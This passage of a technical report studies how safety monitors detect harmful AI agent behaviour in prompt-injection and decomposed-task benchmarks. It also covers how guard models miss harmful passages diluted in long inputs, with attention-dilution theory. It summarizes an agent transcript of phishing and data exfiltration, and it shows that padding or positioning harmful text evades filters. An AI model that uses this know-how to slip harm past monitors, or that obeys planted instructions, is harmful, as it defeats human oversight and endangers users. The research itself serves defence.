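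The action monitor reads the same text but rates what the agent did, and its AUC was 0.985. Pramod and colleagues found the same pattern with another monitor, which had rated the user's messages and the tool results. When they rewrote its instructions to include the agent's messages and ask about the agent's latest action, the AUC rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma as the monitor and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Alibaba's Qwen3.6.

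Every injection transcript in the benchmark contains a planted instruction, including the transcripts that count as harmless. The content monitor's low score therefore reflects how well it tells obedience from refusal, not how well it tells a poisoned document from a clean one. A filter that screens documents before an agent reads them only has to do the second, and it would be right to give a high score to a contract with a planted instruction.

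Guard models trained for content moderation had a similar difficulty even when they received the whole transcript. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.913 on decomposed tasks and 0.803 on injection, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had 0.897 and 0.634. These models classify text by categories of harmful content, none of which describes an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with a policy list written for the benchmark raised its AUC on decomposed tasks to 0.928 but did not change its AUC on injection.

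### The harm window and early flags

AUC and recall give credit for a flag anywhere in a transcript. A flag after the agent has sent stolen data comes too late to help, and a flag on the opening message of every long task would make agents unusable. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window. It opens at *E*, the first message in which the agent commits to a harmful action, and closes at *X*, the tool call that carries out the overall goal. If *t*\* is the position of the monitor's first flag, then

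interval credit = share of harmful transcripts in which *E* ≤ *t*\* ≤ *X*.

Only the first flag counts, because in a real deployment it would stop the agent.

In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the agent drafts an email at message 14 that would trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords, and it commits to sending the email at message 25. It later logs in with the passwords, announces at message 67 that it will send the company's financial data to the attacker, and does so at message 68. The window runs from 25 to 68. A first flag at 14 gets no credit because the email is still a draft, and neither does one at 71, because the agent has already sent the data. This window is unusually wide. The median is 10 messages for decomposed tasks and 2 for injection, where the agent reads the planted instruction and acts on it almost at once.

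Raising the threshold can only lower recall, but it can improve the timing. If a monitor rates message 14 at 6 and message 25 at 9, a threshold of 5 produces an early flag and a threshold of 8 a timely one. The highest interval credit for each monitor therefore depends on finding a favourable threshold, and in the main results Pramod and colleagues picked it using the same transcripts on which they report the score. They also ran a fairer test, in which they set the threshold using 58 harmless transcripts and then measured performance on the rest. The results for decomposed tasks were:

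| Monitor | Interval credit, threshold chosen on the test set | Interval credit, threshold fixed beforehand | Early first flags, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-message | 0.334 | 0.334 | 44% |
| Content | 0.166 | 0.038 | 89% |
| Action | 0.433 | 0.214 | 74% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.495 | 0.378 | 52% |

The extract-and-evaluate monitor ranks first for timing under both methods of setting the threshold, though its first flag fell inside the window in fewer than half of the harmful transcripts. The one-message monitor ranks above the action monitor when the threshold is fixed beforehand. When the harmless transcripts used to set the threshold were chosen at random 500 times, interval credit for decomposed tasks was on average about 0.12 lower than in the main results, while recall hardly changed. The finding that history improves detection therefore doesn't depend on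 how the researchers chose the threshold, but their ranking of monitors by timing partly does. On injection, the action monitor's flags were well timed under both methods, with interval credit of about 0.94.

Nearly all the badly timed flags on decomposed tasks were early; late ones made up at most 3% for any monitor. The content monitor scored poorly partly because it rates the user's messages as well as the agent's, so it often flags a harmful request one message before the agent agrees to it, which counts as early. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its ratings of the agent's messages, its best interval credit rose from 0.166 to 0.410, close to the action monitor's 0.433.

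They also examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen fell on preparation for the harmful task, such as drafting the deceptive email or profiling the person it would target. Two fell on actions that were already harmful, so the label for the start of the window was a few steps late. One flag had no basis. Anyone who mainly wants to prevent harm might welcome the flags on preparation, since they would have stopped a real attack before it did any damage. Pramod and colleagues accept that interval credit therefore understates detection.

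The start of the window is a matter of judgment. Claude Opus 5 chose the message where it starts in each decomposed task. When the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol label 40 transcripts independently, it chose the same message as Claude Opus 5 in 27 of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all.

### Flags on requests the agent refused

An early flag is more clearly a problem when the agent would have refused anyway. To measure this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful transcripts up to the point where the agent first commits to harm and ended each copy with a refusal. They counted any flag on these copies as a false positive because the agent never carried out the harmful step. With thresholds that met the 10% limit on ordinary harmless tasks, the one-message monitor flagged 28% of these copies, the action monitor 47% and the content monitor 95%.

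The content monitor reacted to the refusals themselves, giving them an average score of 9.3 out of 10. When an agent refuses, it usually explains that the requests look like preparation for fraud or harassment, and a monitor rating the intent of the requests so far treats this explanation as further evidence of bad intent. The action monitor gave the same refusals an average of 1.0. All its flags came from earlier steps, in which the agent had helped with preparation.

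Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what they are used for. If a flag interrupts the agent, it achieves nothing, because the agent was about to stop. If it sends the user's account to a human reviewer, it may be justified, because the user did ask for help with something harmful. The benchmark's definition suits monitors that interrupt the agent. Pramod and colleagues concede that flagging these exchanges is reasonable for a monitor designed to judge the user's requests, but point out that each such flag uses up review time meant for attacks that are succeeding.

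### The cost of rereading

A monitor that reads one message at a time processes each message once. A monitor that rereads the full history after every message processes the first message again and again, so the amount of text grows with the square of the number of messages. For a transcript of 30 messages with 200 tokens each, the one-message monitor reads 6,000 tokens, while the full-history monitor reads

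200 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 93,000.

Reusing stored calculations, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, can avoid much of this work. The extract-and-evaluate monitor also needs two steps for every message from the agent.

A smaller model can reduce the cost, but detection suffers more on injection than on decomposed tasks. When Pramod and colleagues switched the action monitor from the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to the 2-billion-parameter version, its AUC fell from 0.953 to 0.901 on decomposed tasks and from 0.984 to 0.814 on injection. Having the monitor reason at length before each score was a poor use of money. With Qwen3.6, the monitor wrote 38 to 113 times as much text, and its AUC fell slightly under all four sets of instructions they tried. With Gemma, the AUC rose by 0.013 to 0.036, but the monitor wrote 49 to 80 times as much text in the cases where they recorded output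 length.

A monitor that reads more text can also overlook a harmful step among the additional harmless material, and the benchmark tests this only lightly. The decomposed tasks average 30 messages, or 42 when the user mixes in harmless requests. The added requests lowered recall by one to five percentage points for every Gemma monitor that could meet the 10% limit.

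## How detection falls when harmful text is surrounded by harmless text

Real inputs can contain far more harmless text than Pramod and colleagues added to their transcripts. A harmful 60-word clause in a 24,000-word contract makes up 0.25% of the text that a holistic filter scores. When researchers hid short harmful passages in long harmless texts, most guard models missed more than half of those in the longest texts.

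### A harmful passage in an encyclopedia

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test in *LongGuard*. In this test, a short passage (the needle) is hidden in a long neutral text (the haystack) to check whether a model still detects it. Their needles were prompts and responses already labelled safe or unsafe in 17 public safety benchmarks. For the haystack, they cut English Wikipedia articles into chunks of up to 2,048 characters, ran several guard models on them, and discarded any chunk that at least one model flagged. They did this because harmful filler could trigger a flag even if the tested model missed the needle.

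The finished inputs came in eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, each double the one before. The needle was at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end, and the filler was either random or close to the needle's topic. A guard model passed if it gave the whole input the needle's original label. At each length, every model judged 2,200 harmful inputs and 1,600 harmless ones.

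This scoring treats a harmful passage as equally harmful whatever surrounds it. That is reasonable for a request for dangerous instructions, which the main model could answer however much text surrounds it. It is less reasonable for an abusive comment, which might look like a quotation in the middle of an encyclopedia article. Chen and colleagues combine the results for all kinds of harm, so some of the missed passages may be ones a human moderator would also let through.

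### Recall from 256 to 32,768 words

Mean unsafe recall fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768 words. The table gives recall for six of the 13 models at five lengths, and their false-positive rates at the shortest and longest.

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False-positive rate, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16% to 43% |
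| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 7% to 1% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 8% to 15% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 15% to 5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 33% to 22% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 19% to 20% |
| Mean of 13 models | 76.0% | 63.7% | 44.9% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 14% to 14% |

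More than half of the average loss occurred by 4,096 words, which is about ten pages. The models differed widely. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, caught only 2 of the 2,200 harmful inputs at the greatest length, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lost 15 percentage points over the whole range. OpenAI's model reasons before it gives a verdict, but reasoning alone can't explain its smaller loss. GuardReasoner and an Nvidia model, which also write out their reasoning, lost 44 and 63 points. PolyGuard had the second-highest recall at 32,768 words, but it flagged a third of the harmless inputs at 256 words. Newer models had the problem too. YuFeng-XGuard, which its developers described in 2026, fell from 83.0% to 32.4%.

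Chen and colleagues list 15 rows of results for 13 models because two Qwen3Guard models each appear twice, once with a strict setting and once with a loose one. These models can label a text "controversial", which the strict setting counts as unsafe and the loose setting as safe. The means of 76.0% and 25.1% match the 13 models with the strict setting, while averaging all 15 rows gives 73.1% and 23.0%. Average recall never rises as the text gets longer, so the paper calls the decline monotonic, but recall does rise for some models. NemotronGuard V2 recovered by 8 points between 4,096 and 32,768 words, and NemotronGuard V3 and Llama Guard 4 rose slightly between the last two lengths.

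At 32,768 words, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuard V3's contained no verdict in the expected format. Chen and colleagues counted each of these as an error, which is why WildGuard's false-positive rate rose while its recall fell sharply. A service could block any input that produces no readable verdict. This would stop some of the harmful inputs that these models missed, but also many long harmless ones.

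Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 instead flagged fewer inputs of both kinds, harmful and harmless, as the text grew. Qwen3Guard's two settings allow a partial check of whether a lower threshold would restore the lost recall. At 256 words, the loose setting caught 56.5% of harmful inputs at a false-positive rate of 3.6%. At 32,768 words, even the strict setting, which flags more readily, caught only 33.5%, at a false-positive rate of 4.8%. The model had therefore become worse at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones, and changing the threshold would not fully fix that.

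### Separating share from length

Adding filler makes the input longer and the harmful passage a smaller share of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues built a control set by repeating a harmful passage until it filled the input. Harmful text makes up 100% of such an input at any length, so a shrinking share cannot explain a fall in recall in this set.

| Input | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall in points |
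|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage in filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| Harmful passage repeated to full length | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that detection falls mainly because the harmful text makes up a smaller share of the input, which they call dilution. They attribute the fall in the control to length itself, for example because the input nears the limit of what a model can read. By this account, length explains about 18 of the 51 points and dilution the other 33.

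But repetition also gives the model more chances to detect the harm. An 80-word passage appears about three times in an input of 256 words and about 410 times in one of 32,768, and some copies are at the very beginning, where detection is usually better. If the extra copies help, length by itself lowers detection by more than 18 points. The 18 points could also overstate the effect of length, because guard models have probably seen few texts that repeat one paragraph 400 times, and the oddity of the input may cause some of the misses.

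The difficulty comes from the definition of share:

share = harmful words ÷ total words.

Changing an input's length also changes either the number or the share of harmful words. The filler test keeps the number constant, and the repetition test keeps the share constant. The control still shows that most of these models can flag a very long input when the harm is everywhere in it. The split of 33 points to 18 is only a rough estimate.

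Research on other tasks suggests that input length has a separate effect on performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* tested five LLMs on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew. These tasks require more than noticing a harmful passage, so the percentages do not apply to guard models.

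Chen and colleagues also grouped the filler inputs by the needle's share of the text. For prompts, recall was 73.7% when the needle made up at least half of the text and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%, as the clause in the 24,000-word contract would. For responses, recall was 83.5% and 33.6%. These groups also differ in length, because an 80-word needle falls below 0.5% only in inputs of more than 16,000 words. To test the effect of share alone, a tester would have to keep the length fixed and replace harmless text with harmful text.

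### Judging sentences singly or together

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) reports such a test on three general-purpose models from 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). None is a guard model, so the researchers gave each one a definition of the harm to look for. The test texts were short, mostly single sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, and were labeled for hate speech, offensive language or toxicity.

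They first asked the models about one sentence at a time, which is component-level evaluation with very small parts. The next table compares the share of sentences each model flagged with the share that was harmful.

| Type of harm | Truly harmful | Flagged by Llama 3 | Flagged by Qwen2.5 | Flagged by Mistral | Range of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 38.1% | 71.1% | 45.9% | 70.2% | 70.5–90.0% |
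| Offensive language | 33.2% | 68.6% | 46.9% | 59.0% | 77.3–89.4% |
| Toxicity | 10.8% | 37.5% | 21.6% | 37.0% | 94.5–98.4% |

The models found most of the harmful sentences but raised many false alarms. Qwen2.5, the most accurate of the three, wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless sentences in the toxicity data. If these errors were independent, the component rule would flag about 93% of prompts made up of 20 harmless sentences.

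The researchers then mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random, numbered them, and asked each model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. The prompts had 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens, and harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the text. The researchers generated 128 prompts for each combination of settings.

When the models judged the sentences together instead of one at a time, the share they flagged was much closer to the true share, but recall was lower. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a model can estimate from the mixture roughly how many sentences are harmful without being able to tell which ones. The change of task may also have lowered recall, since answering yes or no about one sentence is simpler than listing the numbers of the harmful ones, and a model can recognise a harmful sentence but leave its number out.

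At a fixed prompt length, recall rose as the share of harmful sentences increased. Length cannot explain this result, but the number of harmful sentences might, since it again rose with the share. In a separate test, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200. Recall and precision both fell, as LongGuard's results would suggest, even though these prompts were only a few pages long.

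Performance averaged over the harmful and harmless classes was best when about 25% of the text was harmful. When half was harmful, the average was lower because the models became worse at recognising harmless sentences. The lower average does not mean that they missed more harm.

This study measures recall over sentences, while LongGuard measures it over whole inputs. A filter needs to find only one harmful sentence to stop a prompt. A prompt of 6,000 tokens with 5% harmful text contains about ten harmful sentences. If a model had a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it would miss all ten in about 1 in 1,000 prompts. The drop in recall therefore matters most when an input contains a single harmful sentence, or when a moderator has to remove every harmful sentence from a discussion.

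### Position in the text

Detection also depends on where the harmful passage appears. In LongGuard's prompts, harmful passages at the start or end were easier to detect than those in between. The difference in recall was 6.7 points at 256 words and 30.9 points at 16,384. In responses, passages at the start were the easiest to detect at every length, while those at the end were about as hard to detect as those in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that guard models check both ends of a user's message for instructions but classify a reply mainly by how it begins.

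At the greatest length, recall for needles at the end of prompts dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%, and the advantage of that position shrank. Models also failed more often to produce a readable verdict at this length, so the cause is hard to identify.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser concentrated the harmful sentences in one third of a 1,500-token prompt. The models generally detected them best in the first third and worst in the last, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle third on two of the three datasets. Both studies found that detection is better when harmful text comes early, but their results differ for harmful text at the end. They used different models, lengths and tasks, so the reason for this difference is unclear. A developer who tests a filter only with harmful text at the start of the input will probably overestimate its recall.

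### Explicit and implicit harm

Ghorbanpour and Fraser also compared explicit harm, such as a slur or an open insult, with implicit harm, which a reader has to infer. Even with single sentences, the models missed implicit harm more often. These are Qwen2.5's results on samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences:

| Type of harm | Recall, explicit | Recall, implicit |
|---|---|---|
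| Hate speech | 88.5% | 68.6% |
| Offensive language | 86.6% | 59.1% |
| Toxicity | 98.2% | 87.9% |

Llama 3 and Mistral also had higher recall for explicit harm than for implicit harm on all three datasets. This gap remained when the models judged many sentences together in prompts of 1,500 tokens. The surrounding text cannot be its only cause, because the gap also appeared with single sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser compared the two types of harm in only one length of mixed prompt, so their results do not show whether recall for implicit harm falls faster as more text is added.

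### Different kinds of filler

In LongGuard, recall was on average 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with related Wikipedia filler than with random filler, depending on the length, although one might expect a harmful passage to be harder to find among text on the same topic. The one clear exception was gpt-oss-safeguard.

Chen and colleagues think that related text keeps the model's internal signals of risk active, while random text lets them fade. Filler on a sensitive topic might instead raise the score of any input, whether or not the needle is harmful. Comparing false-positive rates for related and random filler would help decide between these explanations.

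Encyclopedia articles are also an unusual setting for a harmful request. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with real chatbot conversations, program code and Chinese Wikipedia articles. They used six of the 13 models, the same six whose attention they measured. Mean unsafe recall was as follows:

| Filler | 256 words | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
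| Conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 30.3% | 27.3% | 41.3 |
| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 57.0% | 49.0% | 34.7 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 38.7% | 33.0 |

In the main test, which used English Wikipedia as filler, the same six models lost about 50 points. Each figure for the new fillers is based on only 50 harmful passages per length, so the ranking of the fillers is uncertain. However, the falls are so large that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the problem is clearly not limited to English encyclopedia text. None of the fillers forms a natural document with the harmful passage. The author of a real contract could write a harmful clause in the same style as the rest, which might make it harder to detect than a passage pasted in from a benchmark.

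### Larger models and agent workflows

The models in LongGuard's table have between 4 and 20 billion parameters, but much larger models also miss more harm in longer inputs. *Classifier Context Rot* reports this for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when developers use them as classifiers.

Long records of agents at work are closer to real use than assembled filler. The software company ServiceNow tested guard models on such records in *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on its own guard model of that name. It compared public benchmarks, which consist of prompts and conversations, with an internal set of agent workflows of up to 32,000 tokens. For safety risks, the results were:

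| Guard model | Recall, public benchmarks | Recall, agent workflows | False-positive rate, public benchmarks | False-positive rate, agent workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% | 21% | 6% | 32% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 94% | 25% | 18% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 86% | 46% | 14% | 2% |
| AprielGuard | 89% | 77% | 11% | 2% |

The two sets differ in more than length. The workflows contain tool calls, stored memory and messages between agents, which guard models trained on ordinary conversations may judge poorly. The results for gpt-oss-safeguard suggest that this matters, because it lost 40 points here but only 15 in LongGuard, even at 32,768 words. AprielGuard's smaller loss is weak evidence that its design is better, because ServiceNow trained it on agent workflows and also created the test.

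ServiceNow also tested Llama Prompt Guard 2 under the component rule, splitting longer inputs into overlapping chunks. The classifier's recall for adversarial attacks, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections, was 77% on the public benchmarks and 75% on the agent workflows, but its false-positive rate rose from 17% to 71%.

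## Why attention spreads thin over long inputs

The weights in each attention head sum to 1, so text added to the supplier contract takes weight from the text already there. As the surrounding text grows, a fixed piece of text receives a smaller share of attention, an effect called attention dilution. How fast the share falls depends on how far the attention scores of the important tokens exceed those of other tokens.

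### One target among equal distractors

Suppose a head gives one token in a harmful clause, the target, a score of *s*. It gives each of the other *T* − 1 tokens, the distractors, a score of *s* − *m*. The gap *m* is a logit margin between attention scores, which is separate from the verdict's margin between "unsafe" and "safe". Softmax gives the target a weight of

*a* = exp(*s*) / ( exp(*s*) + (*T* − 1) exp(*s* − *m*) ).

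Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*s*) leaves

*a* = 1 / ( 1 + (*T* − 1) e^(−*m*) ).

With a margin of 5, each distractor has 1/148 of the target's weight. In a 256-token input, the 255 distractors together outweigh the target by 1.7 to 1, so the target's weight is about 0.37. In a 32,768-token input, the 32,767 distractors outweigh it by 221 to 1, and its weight is about 0.0045. The head still ranks the target first by the same margin, but more than 99% of the weight goes to other tokens.

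| Input length *T* | Target's weight at a margin of 5 | Margin needed to keep a weight of 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.37 | 5.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 6.4 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 7.8 |
| 16,384 | 0.0090 | 9.2 |
| 32,768 | 0.0045 | 9.9 |

The last column follows from writing the formula as odds:

*a* / (1 − *a*) = e^*m* / (*T* − 1).

To keep the odds constant, e^*m* has to grow as fast as the number of distractors, so the margin *m* has to rise by the logarithm of that growth. From 256 to 32,768 tokens, the number of distractors grows by a factor of 128.5, so *m* has to rise by ln 128.5, or about 4.9. Each doubling of the length requires about 0.69 more margin. This increase is slow enough that a margin of about 13.3 would be enough even at a million tokens.

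### What the proofs establish

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved an early general version of this result without assuming equal distractors. If a head's highest and lowest scores never differ by more than δ, the weight of any token among *n* lies between e^(−δ)/*n* and e^δ/*n*. Every weight therefore shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. They also proved that a standard transformer's scores have such a limit, because its vocabulary is finite and its layers are continuous functions. The result applies to heads that can attend to the whole input, in BERT-style models as well as generative ones.

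The proof does not show that dilution is severe at any particular length. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in Gemma 2B and 7B, two open models from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average spread was 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. With a spread of 5.69, no token in a file that long can have a weight above about 0.07. But the widest spread in the 2B model was 14.78, and with that spread the upper limit falls below 1 only after about 2.6 million tokens. A wide spread also does not guarantee focus, because a single very low score can produce it.

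Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, narrowed the question to the distractors that score close to the target. Their score-dilution lemma states that if at least *k* distractors score no more than Δ below the target, then

*a* ≤ 1 / ( 1 + *k* e^(−Δ) ).

The target's attention weight tends to zero as the input grows if a fixed fraction of the tokens score within a fixed distance of it. For example, if 1% of the tokens in a 32,768-token input score within 2 of the target, its weight cannot exceed about 0.022.

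Their second lemma, the logarithmic margin requirement, gives a margin that is large enough. The target receives a weight of at least 1 − ε if its score exceeds that of every distractor by

ln( (*T* − 1)(1 − ε) / ε ).

For a weight of 0.9, this margin is 7.7 at 256 tokens and 12.6 at 32,768. Despite its name, the lemma states a sufficient condition. The full margin is necessary only in the worst case, when every distractor scores as high as the margin allows. If most distractors score far lower, the target can keep its weight with a smaller lead over the highest-scoring distractor.

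Both lemmas apply to a single attention layer with fixed parameters and one relevant position. They define successful retrieval as an attention weight above a chosen threshold, so they don't address whether the model answers correctly. Bansal and colleagues tested answers separately with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, planting a one-line bug in up to 10,000 lines of code and one error in a log of up to 500 bank operations. Accuracy fell sharply as the surrounding material grew, which is consistent with the lemmas, but the drop could have other causes.

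Letting the models reason before answering helped with short inputs but barely helped with long ones. The proposed explanation is that reasoning tokens gather information through the same diluted attention, so the share of the target's signal that each token can pass on is at most its own attention weight on the target. This fits GuardReasoner's large losses in LongGuard. But if one reasoning token does attend to the harmful clause, the model can write down what it found, and later tokens can attend to that text instead of searching the contract again.

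Bansal and colleagues instead propose using the extra computation to briefly train the model on the input itself, changing only the parameters that produce queries. This changes the attention scores and can widen the target's margin. With the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method raised average results by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-document benchmarks.

### When the surrounding text resembles the target

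Real distractors do not all compete equally. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave language models a question, one passage that contained the answer, and many that did not. "Easy" distractors repeated a line of filler about grass, sky and sun, "random" ones came from arbitrary Wikipedia articles, and "hard" ones were Wikipedia passages on the question's topic. The researchers kept the input length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors.

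Accuracy fell steeply over the first 10% of hard distractors and then much more slowly. When Qwen2.5-7B was tested on 128,000-token inputs with easy filler, the first 10% caused 58% of the total drop in accuracy on one set of questions. If every hard distractor did equal damage, the figure would be 10%.

To explain this, Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in Llama 3.1 8B, using the small group of heads that scored the answer passage highest. The passage scored about 7 to 10 higher than easy distractors but only 2 to 3 higher than hard ones. The two margins differed by 5.83 on average. Since e^5.83 is about 340, one hard token gets as much attention weight as about 340 easy tokens. When hard tokens make up 10% of the distractors, they get about 97% of the distractors' total weight.

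The effect on a single target token is easy to calculate. Take *T* = 32,768, a margin of 8.33 over easy distractors and one of 2.5 over hard distractors, which differ by the measured average:

| Hard distractors | Target's weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.112 |
| 1% | 0.028 |
| 10% | 0.0036 |
| 100% | 0.0004 |

When hard distractors make up 1% of all distractors, the target loses three quarters of its weight. The measured gap between the margins also shrank as hard distractors became more common, from 8.0 at 1% to 4.1 at 90%. The figure of 340 is therefore an average over very different mixtures.

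This suggests that harmless text on the same subject could hide a harmful passage from a safety filter better than unrelated text. A page of ordinary laboratory safety advice might compete for attention with a dangerous chemistry request more strongly than a page of payment terms. But a guard model's task is to detect harm, not to answer a question about chemistry, so its hardest distractors may be harmless passages that look dangerous, such as news reports or quoted threats, whatever their topic.

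LongGuard does not support the simpler prediction, because Chen and colleagues found slightly higher recall with related filler than with random filler. But they screened out filler that guard models flagged, which probably removed many of the strongest competitors for attention. Their test leaves open how much harmless but dangerous-looking text would interfere.

Another experiment by Gao and colleagues is harder to explain by attention shares. They shortened inputs from about 131,000 tokens to 47,000 in two ways. One removed mostly hard distractors, cutting them from about 105,000 tokens to 21,000. The other removed random distractors and kept about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors. Both improved accuracy by nearly the same amount. If random passages weighed as little as the repeated filler, removing them would have raised the target's weight by only about 1%. Either random passages compete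 much more strongly than filler, or a shorter input helps in a way the softmax formula does not capture. Gao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the shorter context. They tested only question answering, so the size of either effect in a guard model is unknown.

### Why trained models can avoid the worst case

Training can produce margins large enough for long inputs. A target with a margin of 10 over every distractor keeps a weight of 0.40 at 32,768 tokens, and Llama's margins over easy filler reached about that level. But Veličković and colleagues proved that a head can spread its scores further apart only through larger parameters or larger input vectors, and they warn that large parameters encourage overfitting and make the wrong token more likely to get the highest score.

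A model also has many attention heads, and only some of them need to pick out the harmful clause. If one head specialises in threats and another in requests for instructions, each can ignore most of the contract, and later layers can combine their results. Heads in early layers can also copy information about the clause into nearby tokens, making it available to the last token from more positions. If the clause comes near the start, the tokens just after it have few earlier tokens to attend to, which may partly explain why guard models detect early harmful text more easily.

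Many tokens can carry the same evidence. If *k* target tokens all have the same margin, their combined weight is

*k* / ( *k* + (*T* − *k*) e^(−*m*) ).

Eighty target tokens with a margin of 5 have a combined weight of 0.99 at *T* = 256 and 0.27 at *T* = 32,768, where the combined weight is about 60 times that of a lone target token. These weights are optimistic, because a real passage may contain only a few telling words.

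The formula also shows why the share of harmful text matters separately from the length. If the number of target tokens grows in proportion to *T*, their combined weight stays constant. Dilution by harmless text therefore cannot explain the 18-point fall in recall that Chen and colleagues found in their control set of repeated harmful passages. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists other reasons why models use long inputs poorly, including too little training on the later positions.

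Even when the attention weight on a target token falls, the model may still answer correctly. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained very small transformers to copy a token from a fixed distance before the end of a sequence. They trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 48. In models that encode relative position, attention peaked on the correct token at every length. When the task was to copy the token just before the last, the fitted attention weight on that token fell from about 0.94 at 12 tokens to 0.54 at 48, while accuracy fell from 100% to 83%.

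Singh and colleagues derive the same formula as a lower limit on the target's weight, with *m* set to the target's smallest margin over any distractor. The observed weights were well above this limit because most distractors scored lower than the highest-scoring one.

### Making softmax depend on length

Since the necessary margin grows with the logarithm of the length, one remedy is to multiply the scores by that logarithm. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, replaced the usual weights with

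*a*ⱼ = exp( *c* *s*ⱼ ) / ( exp( *c* *s*₁ ) + … + exp( *c* *s*ₙ ) ), where *c* = λ ln *n*.

Here *n* is the number of tokens and λ is a parameter that each head learns. For one target among equal distractors, the weight becomes

*a* = 1 / ( 1 + (*n* − 1) *n*^(−λ*m*) ).

If *m* is greater than 1/λ, the target's weight approaches 1 as the input grows. If *m* is smaller, the weight still approaches zero, though more slowly than with ordinary softmax. Nakanishi illustrates the method with λ = 0.43, which puts the threshold at a margin of about 2.3:

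| Method and margin | Weight at 256 tokens | Weight at 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, margin 5 | 0.37 | 0.0045 |
| Length-aware softmax, margin 5 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| Ordinary softmax, margin 2 | 0.028 | 0.0002 |
| Length-aware softmax, margin 2 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The method's scaling gives more weight to whichever token already scores highest, even if that token is harmless.

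Nakanishi arrived at the logarithm partly by experiment. He trained a small language model that could learn a separate scaling factor for each input length, and the learned factors closely followed a logarithmic curve. Models trained with the new softmax on 1,024 tokens could still retrieve a planted fact fairly accurately at about ten times that length. Models that switched to it after ordinary training gained less. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) compares ways of encoding position and reports that the new softmax helped with longer inputs under almost all of them.

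In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove, for a simplified model, that logarithmic scaling marks the boundary between two failures. With too little scaling, the tokens' vectors all collapse towards one direction, while with too much, each token attends only to itself, so the tokens stop exchanging information. This result gives a theoretical reason for the similar scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending the length of text a model can handle.

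Logarithmic scaling does not fit every case, because a longer input can contain stronger competitors as well as more of them. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the keys as random points on a sphere. As the number of points *n* increases, some fall closer to the query, and the scaling needed to pick out the closest ones grows as *n*^(2/(*d*−1)) in *d* dimensions. Under other models of the scores, it grows as the square root of the logarithm of *n*. Bruno and colleagues conclude that the right scaling depends on how the competing scores are distributed. A guard model tuned on encyclopedia filler might therefore need different scaling for contracts or code.

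### A test with a million tokens

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tested dilution and two remedies at a much larger scale. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a collection of documents and a question, then write the code identifying the document that answers it. They trained it on 256 documents at a time. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, they tested it with up to 10,000 documents, or about 950,000 tokens.

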